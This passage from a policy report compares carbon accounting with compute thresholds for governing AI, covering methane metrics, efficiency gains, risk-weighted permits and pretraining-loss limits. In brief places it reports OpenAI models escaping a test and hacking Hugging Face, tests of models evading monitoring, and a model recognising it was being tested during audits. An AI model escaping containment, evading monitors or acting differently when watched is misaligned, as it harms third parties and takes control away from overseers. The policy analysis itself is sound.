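This makes emissions much easier to account for. The power stations in the earlier example, which emit 2.4 million tonnes a year, add about a millionth of a degree of warming each year, whether they supply a hospital or a casino. A cut of 2.4 million tonnes in another country would offset a year of that warming. It hardly matters when the carbon dioxide is emitted either. The IPCC has high confidence in the relation between cumulative emissions and warming up to 2050, as long as the world still emits more than it removes, but there is limited evidence on whether the relation would hold if removals exceeded emissions.

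Warming is proportional to the carbon dioxide emitted, but harm follows warming only roughly. A 2025 reassessment of the relation between emissions and warming by the WCRP, an international climate research programme, covers global temperature but not regional climate or impacts. Some impacts grow faster than temperature. The IPCC expects seas to rise by 2 to 3 metres over the next 2,000 years if warming stops at 1.5 °C, and by 19 to 22 metres if it reaches 5 °C. It has low confidence in these figures, but they imply about eight times the sea-level rise for little more than three times the warming. The chance of abrupt changes, such as the collapse of an ice sheet, also grows as the planet warms.

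Emissions accounts remain useful despite this, because the damage still depends on the total. If countries emit e₁, e₂ and so on, then:

damage = D(e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ)

Even if the function D curves steeply upwards, the next tonne does the same damage whoever emits it. Compute would therefore work as carbon does if harm depended only on total compute, even if the two were not proportional.

### Converting methane

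The carbon unit is partly a convention, as the treatment of methane shows. Methane stays in the air for about 12 years, so if a herd of cattle emits the same amount every year, old methane breaks down about as fast as the herd adds more, and the concentration stays roughly level. But carbon dioxide from a steady source keeps accumulating. Inventories don't reflect this difference, because they multiply each tonne of methane by the same 100-year global warming potential (GWP100), 28 in the earlier example, whether the source is old or new.

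An alternative metric, GWP-star, counts mainly the change in emissions. In a common version of the formula, E(t) is this year's methane in ordinary CO2-equivalent and E(t − 20) is the figure from twenty years earlier:

GWP-star emissions = 4.53 × E(t) − 4.25 × E(t − 20)

The table applies both methods to three illustrative herds. All figures are in tonnes a year.

| Herd | Methane 20 years ago | Methane now | CO2-equivalent, GWP100 | CO2-equivalent, GWP-star |
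|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 10,000 | 10,000 | 280,000 | 78,000 |
| New | 0 | 10,000 | 280,000 | 1,268,000 |
| Shrinking | 10,000 | 9,000 | 252,000 | −48,000 |

GWP100 gives the steady herd and the new herd the same figure, although their effects on temperature over these two decades differ about sixteenfold. *Q&A*, an explainer for the climate news site Carbon Brief (Dwyer, 2025), quotes the IPCC's finding that GWP100 overstates the effect of constant methane emissions by a factor of 3 to 4 but understates the effect of a new source by a factor of 4 to 5 over its first 20 years.

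GWP-star is controversial because it can give a negative figure to a source that is still emitting, as it does for the shrinking herd, which emits 9,000 tonnes of methane a year. Oeko-Institut's *Metrics for methane emissions* argues that such results make the metric hard to use for planning, and prefers GWP100. Joeri Rogelj, a climate scientist at Imperial College London, told Dwyer that countries with high past emissions could earn credit for very modest cuts. Myles Allen of Oxford, who helped to create the metric, replies that people happily call a country climate-neutral once its carbon dioxide emissions reach zero, even though its past emissions are still warming the planet. A slowly shrinking herd is in the same position.

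This dispute affects policy. In October 2025 New Zealand weakened its 2050 target for cutting methane from livestock and other biological sources from 24–47 per cent to 14–24 per cent, in line with a "no additional warming" approach. In May 2026, 42 scientists and other academics warned against using such approaches to justify weaker targets (*Scientist statement on misuse of new approaches to methane*, University College Cork, 2026). New York, California and Maryland have adopted the 20-year value for methane, around 80, instead of GWP100 (The Methane Project, Cornell University, 2026).

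Climate policy also relies on an imperfect unit, CO2-equivalent. Rogelj and Allen disagree about how to condense methane's effect on temperature into one number, and about who should get credit for an emissions cut. But they agree on the effect itself, which a climate model can calculate. AI has no known effect of that kind to condense. The H100-equivalent compares chips only by speed. To match CO2-equivalent, a unit for AI would have to convert computing by the danger it creates.

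### Ten small runs and one large one

Ten training runs of 10^25 FLOP use as much compute as one run of 10^26, but they produce ten weaker models that can't simply be added together into a strong one. Each step of training improves the weights from the step before, so ten separate runs repeat the early learning ten times instead of building on it.

The law journal article *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* reports that early versions of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, scored close to zero on an arithmetic test. Scores rose well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP of training compute. Ten training runs of 2 × 10^21 FLOP each would have used the same total and, going by those results, produced ten models that could not do arithmetic.

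Some researchers dispute that abilities appear this suddenly. They argue that the jump comes from marking answers as right or wrong, and that a test with partial credit would show steady progress. According to the article, however, whether an answer is right or wrong is often what matters. The same is true of misuse, since nearly correct instructions for a weapon may be harmless. So the risk from a model can rise sharply at some level of ability even if the underlying improvement is smooth.

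The size of a run also affects how much each operation achieves. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) discusses training methods that help much more in large runs than in small ones. He gives an example, with invented numbers, of a method that makes a run of 10^20 FLOP 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient. Splitting up the larger run would lose most of that benefit.

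Separate runs can also feed into each other, which creates the opposite problem. In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a large "teacher". Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written jointly with Google DeepMind staff, cites DistilBERT, a student that kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities for 3 per cent of the compute. If a teacher takes 10^26 FLOP and each of five students takes 3 per cent of that, the physical total is 1.15 × 10^26. An accountant working out the compute behind each model has to decide whether to count the teacher's. Leaving it out gives each student 3 × 10^24, which makes a capable model look trivial. Including it gives each student 1.03 × 10^26, and the five figures then add up to more than four times the compute actually used.

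The amount an operation adds to a model's capability also depends on what the operation is used for. OpenAI's o1 model was probably GPT-4o with extra training in step-by-step reasoning and more computing time before answering. Epoch AI estimates that the extra training took less than a tenth of the compute used for GPT-4o's pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. The score on a set of hard science questions rose from 48 to 77 per cent. Epoch AI thinks that spending the same compute on more pretraining would have changed almost nothing.

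Pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, might be a better unit than compute. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on it. Loss describes what a training run achieved instead of what it used, so it is closer to capability than a count of operations is. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic, which published its own loss figures in reply to Pachocki.

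*Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that three Claude Sonnet models with nearly identical loss scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 to o3's 149. The companies measured loss on different data and the index used different test settings, so small gaps mean little. Even so, the Sonnet results make it hard to treat loss as a unit of capability, let alone of harm. Anthropic suggests combining several assessments instead, including tests of finished models and of their ability to evade monitoring.

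### The same chips, different uses

A company can use the same chips, and the same amount of compute, to train a dangerous model or to make models safer. These uses affect risk by different amounts and perhaps in opposite directions. A greenhouse-gas inventory subtracts the carbon dioxide that forests absorb, but a plain compute total would count safety research as added risk.

The total number of AI chips reveals little about how they are used. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced frontier developers probably used less than half of them. Meta owned about 2.3 million (not all of them yet running), more than the 1.7 million that OpenAI used. But outside estimates from mid-2025 suggest that around half of Meta's computing went to recommender systems,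 which choose the posts and advertisements people see. Ranking the two companies by the chips they controlled would have put Meta first without showing which was building the more capable model.

One response is to count only the uses of compute that matter. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish, among other figures, how they divide their compute between uses. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, go further and try to write a definition that a law or a voluntary commitment could use. They want to restrict the compute that companies use to improve capabilities while leaving them free to do safety research and serve outside users. Because the boundaries are fuzzy and companies would have a motive to relabel their work, they count doubtful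 cases as capabilities work. They note that counting everything an AI company does would be simpler and harder to evade, but would also limit the safety research they want to protect.

Some dangerous uses need very little compute. MegaSyn, a drug-discovery program, normally avoids toxic molecules. When researchers made it seek them instead, it produced tens of thousands of toxic candidates in under six hours, including known chemical agents. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives this example and adds that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took far less compute to train than leading language models. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, accounted for this by setting its reporting threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

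Risk also depends on what happens after training. A model that its developer keeps on a guarded server is less dangerous than a copy that anyone can download and strip of its safeguards, even though the training compute is identical. If someone steals the weights, a second party has the model, but the training compute doesn't change. Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that the risks increasingly come from the software and tools that developers build around a model, and from the computing power used to run it. More computing power lets a user run more copies at once, for example to carry out cyberattacks or spread disinformation. A full count would include that computing, but it could not distinguish these uses from millions of harmless requests, such as for recipes, that take the same number of operations.

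One developer can matter more than a whole country's total compute. Suppose that country A has 10 million H100-equivalents, all running recommender systems and weather models, and country B has 100,000, or 1 per cent as many. At 40 per cent of top speed, country B's chips could complete a training run of about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, and the result may be the only model in either country that raises safety concerns. No single power station can matter this much, because each adds only a tiny fraction of a degree to the same total warming.

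### Multiplying compute by risk

Christoph's tradable permits are meant to narrow this gap between compute and harm. Each developer would need permits in proportion to its compute, scaled by a risk multiplier based on independent evaluations. Christoph gives no numbers, but the arithmetic might work like this:

permits needed = training compute × risk multiplier

Suppose one permit covers 10^24 weighted operations, and two developers each plan a run of 10^26 FLOP. Evaluators give the first a multiplier of 0.5 because they find it has strong security and safeguards against misuse, and they give the second a multiplier of 2 because it has neither. The first developer then needs 50 permits and the second needs 200. At a million dollars a permit, the second pays $150 million more for the same amount of compute, which gives it a strong reason to invest in safety.

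It also changes what an inspector needs to verify. If the inspector undercounts the second developer's operations by 5 per cent, the developer needs 190 permits instead of 200. If the developer persuades the evaluators that it deserves the lower multiplier, it needs only 50. To avoid as many permits by hiding compute, it would have to conceal three-quarters of the run, or the work of about 24,000 of the 32,000 H100s that a 90-day run of this size requires. Tricking the evaluators would probably be easier. The scheme would then be about as trustworthy as the evaluation, and a more exact count of operations would add little.

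The multiplier brings back the subjective judgements that Christoph hoped to avoid by counting compute. Methane has a multiplier too, but scientists derive it from the gas's physical properties, and it is the same for every cow. Evaluators would have to set a new multiplier for each developer or training run, and if developers need permits before training begins, they would have to do so before there was a finished model to test. They could rely on the developer's safeguards and earlier models, or charge a deposit and settle the bill afterwards, but the initial price would depend on a forecast in both cases.

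The multiplier does not solve the problem of adding up runs, either. At a multiplier of 2, ten runs of 10^25 FLOP need 200 permits in total, the same as one run of 10^26 FLOP. The regulator could raise the multiplier for large runs, but then the result would depend even more on judgement. Trading adds another difficulty, because under these numbers four careful developers could cancel their runs and sell their permits to one careless developer. The scheme counts this as an even exchange, as a carbon market rightly does when one factory emits a tonne less and another a tonne more. The AI exchange is even only if the evaluators were right that the careless run is exactly four times as dangerous as each careful one.

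*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) develops a similar idea, modelled on the risk weights that bank regulators apply to loans. Its measure, Effective Compute-at-Risk, multiplies effective compute (physical compute times the efficiency of the training methods) by two factors between 0 and 1, one for how autonomously the model can act and one for how far its connections to other systems reach. A model with 10^26 FLOP of effective compute, an autonomy factor of 0.8 and a reach factor of 0.05 scores 4 × 10^24. If the company then connects it to many more systems and the reach factor rises to 0.5, the score increases tenfold to 4 × 10^25 without any further training.

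That captures something a plain count misses, but the autonomy scale is relative to the most autonomous system so far. If a rival releases a system twice as autonomous, the first model's factor falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and its score halves, even though it is no safer. A relative scale suits the author's purpose of deciding how large a safety buffer each company needs compared with the rest of the industry, but it would not suit a treaty that had to compare totals from year to year.

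The comparison with banking is still a fair defence of both proposals, because regulators find risk weights for loans useful even though they are estimates. Christoph argues that imperfect pricing is better than none, and even crude multipliers would reward developers for spending on safety. But a bank regulator can demand to see the loans behind the weights. Two rival states would each need similar access to the other's evaluations, and probably to the models as well, to rely on multipliers.

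Unweighted compute is a reasonable unit for some harms. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes tradable allowances in plain FLOP to make AI more efficient and sustainable. Electricity use adds up across data centres and grows with the number of operations, though the amount per operation depends on the chip. The proposal would cap only the computing used to run models for consumers. It would exempt training, the activity Christoph most wants to limit, because a cap on all computing might hold back research.

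### What the correlation can support

Compute is a poor measure of harm, but it correlates with what models can do. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a metric from the research organisation METR called the time horizon, which is the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take people. Time horizons and training compute both grew at steady exponential rates from 2019 to 2025. This is limited evidence that more compute makes models more capable, because any two quantities that grow steadily over the same years will correlate, and training methods were also improving.

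A rough estimate in *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* has the same limitation, which its author acknowledges, but it helps to show where the correlation is informative. If ten times the compute goes with tasks five times as long, then:

task length ∝ compute^0.7

A model with 1,000 times the compute of another would handle tasks about 125 times as long, such as two hours instead of one minute. Better data or a cleverer method is unlikely to close such a gap between models of the same period. But a model with only twice the compute would handle tasks just 1.6 times as long, and differences in method can easily outweigh that. For example, Qwen2 72B, a Chinese model, took roughly as much compute as OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 but handled much longer tasks.

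A correlation of this kind is good enough for choosing which models to examine first. Suppose a regulator has the staff to examine 20 new models a year and developers release 1,000. If it starts with the 20 that used the most compute, it will probably include most of the highly capable general-purpose ones. It can estimate compute before training begins, and small companies and universities will rarely train models large enough to be selected. If it picks a harmless model, it has only done one unnecessary examination. It will miss specialised tools like MegaSyn, so it needs another way to find them.

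*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), one of the main defenses of compute as a metric, calls training compute the most suitable metric now available for identifying models that deserve scrutiny. But it also calls compute an imperfect proxy for risk and says regulators should not use it alone to decide what precautions a model needs. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) is more cautious. It finds that compute has limited power to predict risk because the measure leaves out how developers distribute models and how widely people adopt them. It concludes that compute thresholds may work best as an inexpensive first screen.

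To serve as a filter, compute only has to rank models roughly by danger. A cap on national totals or a market in permits also requires a given amount of compute to carry about the same danger wherever it is used, and the correlation does not support that assumption. More exact counting would not help, so this difference from carbon dioxide is structural. Better science might one day let evaluators rate a model's danger reliably, but governments would then be verifying the rating instead of compute. A treaty could still use compute to decide which developers must submit their models for testing, but it could not set national compute targets and treat meeting them as a reduction in risk, as climate treaties can with carbon dioxide.

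## What do efficiency gains do to a limit set in compute?

Even a threshold that only selects models for testing has to be set at the right level, and that level changes as developers find ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Unlike a limit on emissions, a limit fixed in FLOP therefore weakens over time, permitting more capable models every year.

Suppose the operator of the coal-fired power stations in the earlier example replaces them with ones that need a quarter less coal for the same electricity. Emissions fall from 2.4 to 1.8 million tonnes a year. If the government had capped emissions at 2.4 million tonnes, the operator could now generate a third more electricity, but the cap would allow as much warming as before.

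Suppose a treaty limits training runs to 10^26 FLOP because governments fear the models that larger runs would produce. A developer then finds a method that needs half as many operations for the same result. It can now stay within the limit while training a model that would once have taken 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Efficiency makes both rules easier to obey, but only the climate rule still gives the intended protection.

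### Effective compute

Effective compute is a way to measure this drift. It multiplies the operations in a training run by the efficiency of the training methods:

effective compute = C × A(t)

C is the number of operations, and A(t) is the efficiency of the methods in year t relative to a base year, when A is 1. If methods improve by a factor g each year, then A(t) = g^t, and the number of operations needed for a fixed level of capability falls:

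C(t) = C(0) ÷ g^t

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates g at about 6. The table applies that rate, and a rate half as high, to a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP in the base year. The chip numbers assume 90-day runs on H100s, as in the earlier examples.

| Years later | FLOP needed, g = 6 | H100s | FLOP needed, g = 3 | H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 32,000 | 10^26 | 32,000 |
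| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 5,300 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 10,700 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 890 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,600 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 150 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1,200 |

After three years at the higher rate, 150 chips can do what once took 32,000. They would fit in 19 servers weighing about 2.5 tonnes, and their power draw would fall from 45 megawatts to about 0.2, as much as 160 American homes use. Efficiency gains therefore weaken detection as well as the limit, because a power company could hardly overlook the larger site but would have no reason to notice the smaller one.

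### Where the sixfold figure comes from

Most tests of AI models stop being informative within a few years, because new models answer nearly everything correctly. As a result, models released years apart often have no test in common. Ho and colleagues linked the tests statistically. They gave each model a capability c, and each test a difficulty d and a slope a, which describes how sharply the test separates weaker models from stronger ones:

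expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(c − d)))

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50 per cent on it. Since many models have scores on several tests, the researchers could find the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all the scores and place every model on one scale. They could then estimate how much less compute later models needed to reach the same capability.

An earlier paper with the same lead author, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), found slower progress. It concluded that the compute needed to predict text equally well halved about every eight months, which is a factor of nearly 3 a year. Part of the difference probably comes from what each paper measured. Text prediction mainly reflects pretraining, while test scores also rise when developers improve the later stages of training.

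Run size also matters. If a method helps large runs much more than small ones, as Davidson describes, a researcher who tests it only in small runs will underestimate its value. Davidson thinks this distorts the companies' own figures very little, because they probably measure their progress every few months, and run sizes change little in that time. But the table depends on methods developed for runs of 10^26 FLOP working just as well in runs 200 times smaller. If they don't, a limit erodes more slowly than the table shows.

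Errors in the compute figures can raise or lower the estimated efficiency gain. Epoch AI's estimates of training compute leave out the compute used for side tasks such as generating synthetic data (training text written by another model), which makes some models look more efficient than they are. But if outsiders overestimate the size of recent training runs, they miss some of the gain.

The rate g also need not stay constant. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index of capabilities began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reinforcement learning and models that reason step by step. Greater spending on compute may explain some of that. But the exact rate matters less for a treaty than one might expect, since even a factor of 3 a year reduces the compute needed by 96 per cent in three years.

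### What the developers disclosed in 2026

In a December 2026 post, Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had used less than 10^26 FLOP to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. Public estimates had typically been too high. He attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology article that covers the post in detail, reports that Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single run, even if it did nothing to slow its own research. He still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it.

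In *backslashN's Shortform*, a pseudonymous commenter on the forum LessWrong called this very bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute (backslashN, 2026). The commenter had in mind a proposal called Plan A, under which developers would publish their algorithmic advances. Publication was supposed to be safe because inspectors would monitor every cluster large enough to exploit them. If frontier models need less compute than the planners assumed, unmonitored clusters become dangerous sooner.

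Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for exceptions. The strongest Claude models may have used more than 10^26 FLOP, and he guesses about 3 × 10^26 for Fable 5. If newer methods are three times as efficient, a developer would still need 10^26 FLOP to match Fable 5 today, and more to match its successors. His figures are guesses, but a limit can still cover the most dangerous models, at least for a while, even if it misses most new ones.

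OpenAI disclosed the pretraining loss of 13 models, all measured on the same sample of its own code. During pretraining, a model repeatedly assigns a probability p to the piece of text that actually comes next, and the loss is the average of −log p. A model that always gave the right continuation a probability of 0.5 would have a loss of 0.69 (using natural logarithms), and one that always gave it 0.9 would have a loss of 0.11.

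*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's pretraining loss. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The improvement from GPT-4o (0.904) to GPT-6.2 Astra (0.761) would take six and a half years at the old rate and eleven months at the new one. Standard scaling laws, the formulas that relate loss to compute, would have predicted a slowdown.

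Better methods are only one possible cause. Another LessWrong commenter, gw (2026), argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then caught up all at once by applying two years of ordinary research to a large stock of unused compute. That fits the timing, but a backlog at OpenAI cannot explain why Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026. According to the figures that 机器之心 reproduces, Anthropic's loss dropped from 0.313 to 0.250 between March 2023 and April 2026, and then to 0.225 by November, about twice the earlier yearly rate.

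AI may be speeding up efficiency gains. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably comes from AI helping with the research. If the speed-up continues, a regulator who extrapolates from past efficiency gains will set the next limit too high.

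### What a count of pretraining leaves out

A limit also weakens when developers shift compute to activities the rule does not count. When EU legislators drafted the AI Act, pretraining took 90 to 99 per cent of all training compute, according to Epoch AI, so it hardly mattered whether a rule covered the rest. By 2025 the compute used to train models to reason was growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pretraining.

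The stages after pretraining can add a great deal to a model's capability. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model with reinforcement learning, using about a fifth as much compute as pretraining, and the model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 10 to 71 per cent. Some compute is used outside the training run. A different, stronger model generated synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4, using about a quarter as much compute as phi-4's pretraining. Developers also train reward models, which grade another model's answers during reinforcement learning, and Epoch AI finds that the rules don't count the compute used to train them at all.

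Whether a limit applies can depend on how training compute is defined. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10^25 FLOP for pretraining, 1.5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, 1 × 10^25 for synthetic data and 1 × 10^25 for reward models. The total is 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP, which exceeds a limit of 10^26. If the definition leaves out any one of the four, the count is at most 9.5 × 10^25 and the model falls under the limit.

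Legislators can deal with some of this with broader definitions. A recital of the EU AI Act already includes synthetic data and fine-tuning (further training for particular tasks) in the compute total. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2024 paper by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, instead recommended that regulators count only pretraining, because later training took little compute and developers repeated it many times for the same model. But it also cited estimates that improvements after pretraining could be worth a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. The recommendation was practical when those later stages were small, but the growth of reinforcement learning has made it outdated.

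No definition of training compute can cover what happens after training. A user can let a finished model work on a problem for longer, or connect it to a web browser and tools for running code. OpenAI's o3 performs much better with tools than without them, for the same training compute. In contrast, a power station's emissions from a given amount of coal do not rise when its customers find better uses for the electricity.

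### The thresholds in law

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, secure the model against theft and report serious incidents. The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary, and lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities are comparable to those of models above it.

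*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, compares the frontier AI laws enacted in California, New York and Illinois. California and New York set their compute thresholds at 10^26 operations. California's law, SB 53, requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to recommend changes, which only the legislature can make.

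SB 53, California's AI safety law, has already failed to cover a serious case. In 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the law did not apply (Pho (2026), *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after the hack it asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin (2026), *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, blames the gap on reliance on the compute threshold, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He also concedes that Anthropic does not know how much compute other developers use.

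Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended lowering the compute threshold for large developers to 10^25. This tenfold cut would offset only about 15 months of efficiency gains if efficiency improves sixfold a year, or 25 months if it improves threefold. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently.

### Revising the line, or setting it very low

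Heim and Koessler expected thresholds to need revision. *Training Compute Thresholds* presents them as a first filter, and on that view regulators can deal with erosion through routine updates. According to the paper, better algorithms are a reason to lower a threshold. But regulators might raise it if they learn that the models above it are fairly harmless, if society becomes better at coping with misuse, or if falling costs bring in so many small developers that oversight becomes a burden.

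Whether to raise or lower the limit depends on its purpose. If a regulator wants to examine the most advanced models, it can raise the limit as the frontier advances and stop covering older capabilities. If a certain capability is dangerous in itself, such as helping someone build a weapon, the limit has to fall whenever that capability takes less compute to achieve. Matching what 10^25 FLOP could produce when the EU Act took effect in August 2024 would take only about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP today at the sixfold rate, or about 8 × 10^23 at the threefold rate. A limit that low would cover many developers who are far from the frontier.

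A treaty could also begin with a very low limit and leave a margin for progress. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to prevent the premature creation of superhuman AI, published a draft treaty along these lines. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require monitoring of those between 10^22 and 10^24. The time such a margin buys is:

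years = log(C₀ ÷ L) ÷ log(g)

where C₀ is the compute a dangerous capability takes today and L is the limit. For a capability that now takes 10^26 FLOP, a limit of 10^24 lasts 2.6 years at the sixfold rate and 4.2 years at the threefold rate. The lower line at 10^22 lasts twice as long in each case. These are rough figures, because nobody knows whether methods developed for huge runs would work in runs 10,000 times smaller.

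Low compute limits make verification harder. A training run of 10^24 FLOP needs about 320 H100s for 90 days, while a run of 10^22 FLOP needs one server with eight H100s for 36 days. Inspectors who could once concentrate on a few hundred large data centres would have to account for individual servers.

### Restricting the research

Since the margin depends on g, a treaty could also try to reduce g. If restrictions on research lowered it from 6 to 1.5, the 10^24 limit would last more than eleven years instead of 2.6. MIRI's draft therefore bans research that advances towards superhuman AI or makes the treaty harder to verify, as well as limiting the size of training runs.

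Climate agreements contain nothing similar because they don't need it. The Paris Agreement encourages countries to develop and share cleaner technology, such as a better turbine design, which helps them all meet their targets. But publishing a more efficient training method lets everyone do more with the same amount of compute, including any government that is secretly breaking the limit.

Capping finished models while research continues also creates what Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, call an overhang. Companies would keep discovering better methods without using them in large runs. After two years at the sixfold rate, the unused methods would add up to a 36-fold gain. If governments then lifted the cap, or one company broke it, capabilities could jump almost to where they would have been without it. Thieves could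 steal the methods in the meantime. Larsen and colleagues still support a cap, because the delay is valuable in itself and governments might lift the restrictions gradually or never. But they would much prefer to limit algorithmic research as well.

Verifying such a limit is harder than counting chips. Research is people, code and experiments, and a new training method may fit in a few pages of text. Interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work are the most useful here of the layers of evidence that Baker and colleagues propose, but they depend on somebody talking or making a mistake. As AI systems take over more of the research, fewer people will know enough to report a violation.

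Experiments are a better target because they need chips. Westover and Sheffield treat work that uses little compute as negligible in their definition of capabilities research. Kaplan's view that compute is the key research resource supports this, as do methods that show their value only in large runs. A verifier who could see how developers divide their compute might therefore slow the research without policing ideas. The approach would fail if small experiments were enough, for instance because AI systems became good at predicting the results of large ones. A verifier also could never confirm that no one in a country had found a better method.

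More careful accounting would not remove the need for any of this, so the difference from emissions will last as long as training methods keep improving. An inventory compiler can look up the carbon content of coal, which will be the same next year. The efficiency of a training method varies by year and by company, and the companies hold the best evidence about it. A treaty written in effective compute would have the same problem, because it would require establishing A(t) for each developer.

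### Limiting loss instead

A limit on pretraining loss would avoid some of these difficulties. Better training methods lower the loss, so the limit would account for efficiency gains without anyone having to estimate them. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes using loss (or perplexity, the same measurement on a different scale) to compare developers and inform shared safety standards. Developers would agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and would cross each one only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss sums up many abilities in one number, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who doubts that loss is exactly the right measure but considers it much better than compute alone, because so much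 recent progress has come from efficiency.

OpenAI's models illustrate Kaplan's point that loss does not capture reinforcement learning. The table gives their loss figures and their scores on Anthropic's capabilities index, as 机器之心 reports them.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

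A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, but their scores are more than 15 points apart. The relation between loss and capability also seems to shift over time. METR found no speed-up in capability scores to match the sudden fall in OpenAI's loss.

Loss is also easy to manipulate. Larsen and colleagues imagine a model that gives zero probability to every word containing the letter Z. Its loss would be infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but Kaplan describes subtler ones, such as changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining or adding a second training objective. Customers don't buy a model for its loss, so a developer could make the figure look worse while barely harming the product. To lower the model's score on a broad test of abilities,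 the developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and retrain the model briefly to bring out hidden abilities. They admit that it may be unclear what counts as cheating when a company adopts a new training objective for legitimate reasons.

Kaplan also worries that under a cap on loss, companies would probably take smaller pretrained models and train them harder with reinforcement learning, which can reward bad behaviour if the tasks are badly designed. In Anthropic's automated audits, the misalignment score (lower is better) fell from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest of four related models, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest. This is weak evidence for his view, as he acknowledges, because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely of the four to recognise that it was being tested.

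Comparison between companies is the easiest problem to fix. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own data and in their own units, so for now only the shapes of their curves can be compared. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily build a shared dataset. Pachocki also listed this problem, along with the fact that loss doesn't measure progress outside pretraining, so he and Kaplan disagree less about the weaknesses of loss than about how far to rely on it.

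Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning alongside tests of finished models, and would also track how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to let independent evaluators work inside the companies, where they could test unreleased models. The evaluators would need to test those models because the strongest ones are not always public. Anthropic's best internal model scored 186.3 on its index in November 2026, while its best released model scored 179.4. An inspector can check a count of operations against records of how the chips ran, but checking a capability score requires access to the model and some assurance that the developer has not held back a stronger one.

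## Can AI developers and states report openly without giving away secrets?

An outsider needs access to a developer's models to check them, and that access can expose what makes the models valuable. Emissions reporting seldom creates this conflict, because a government can publish nearly all of its inventory without helping a rival.

### How open emissions data are

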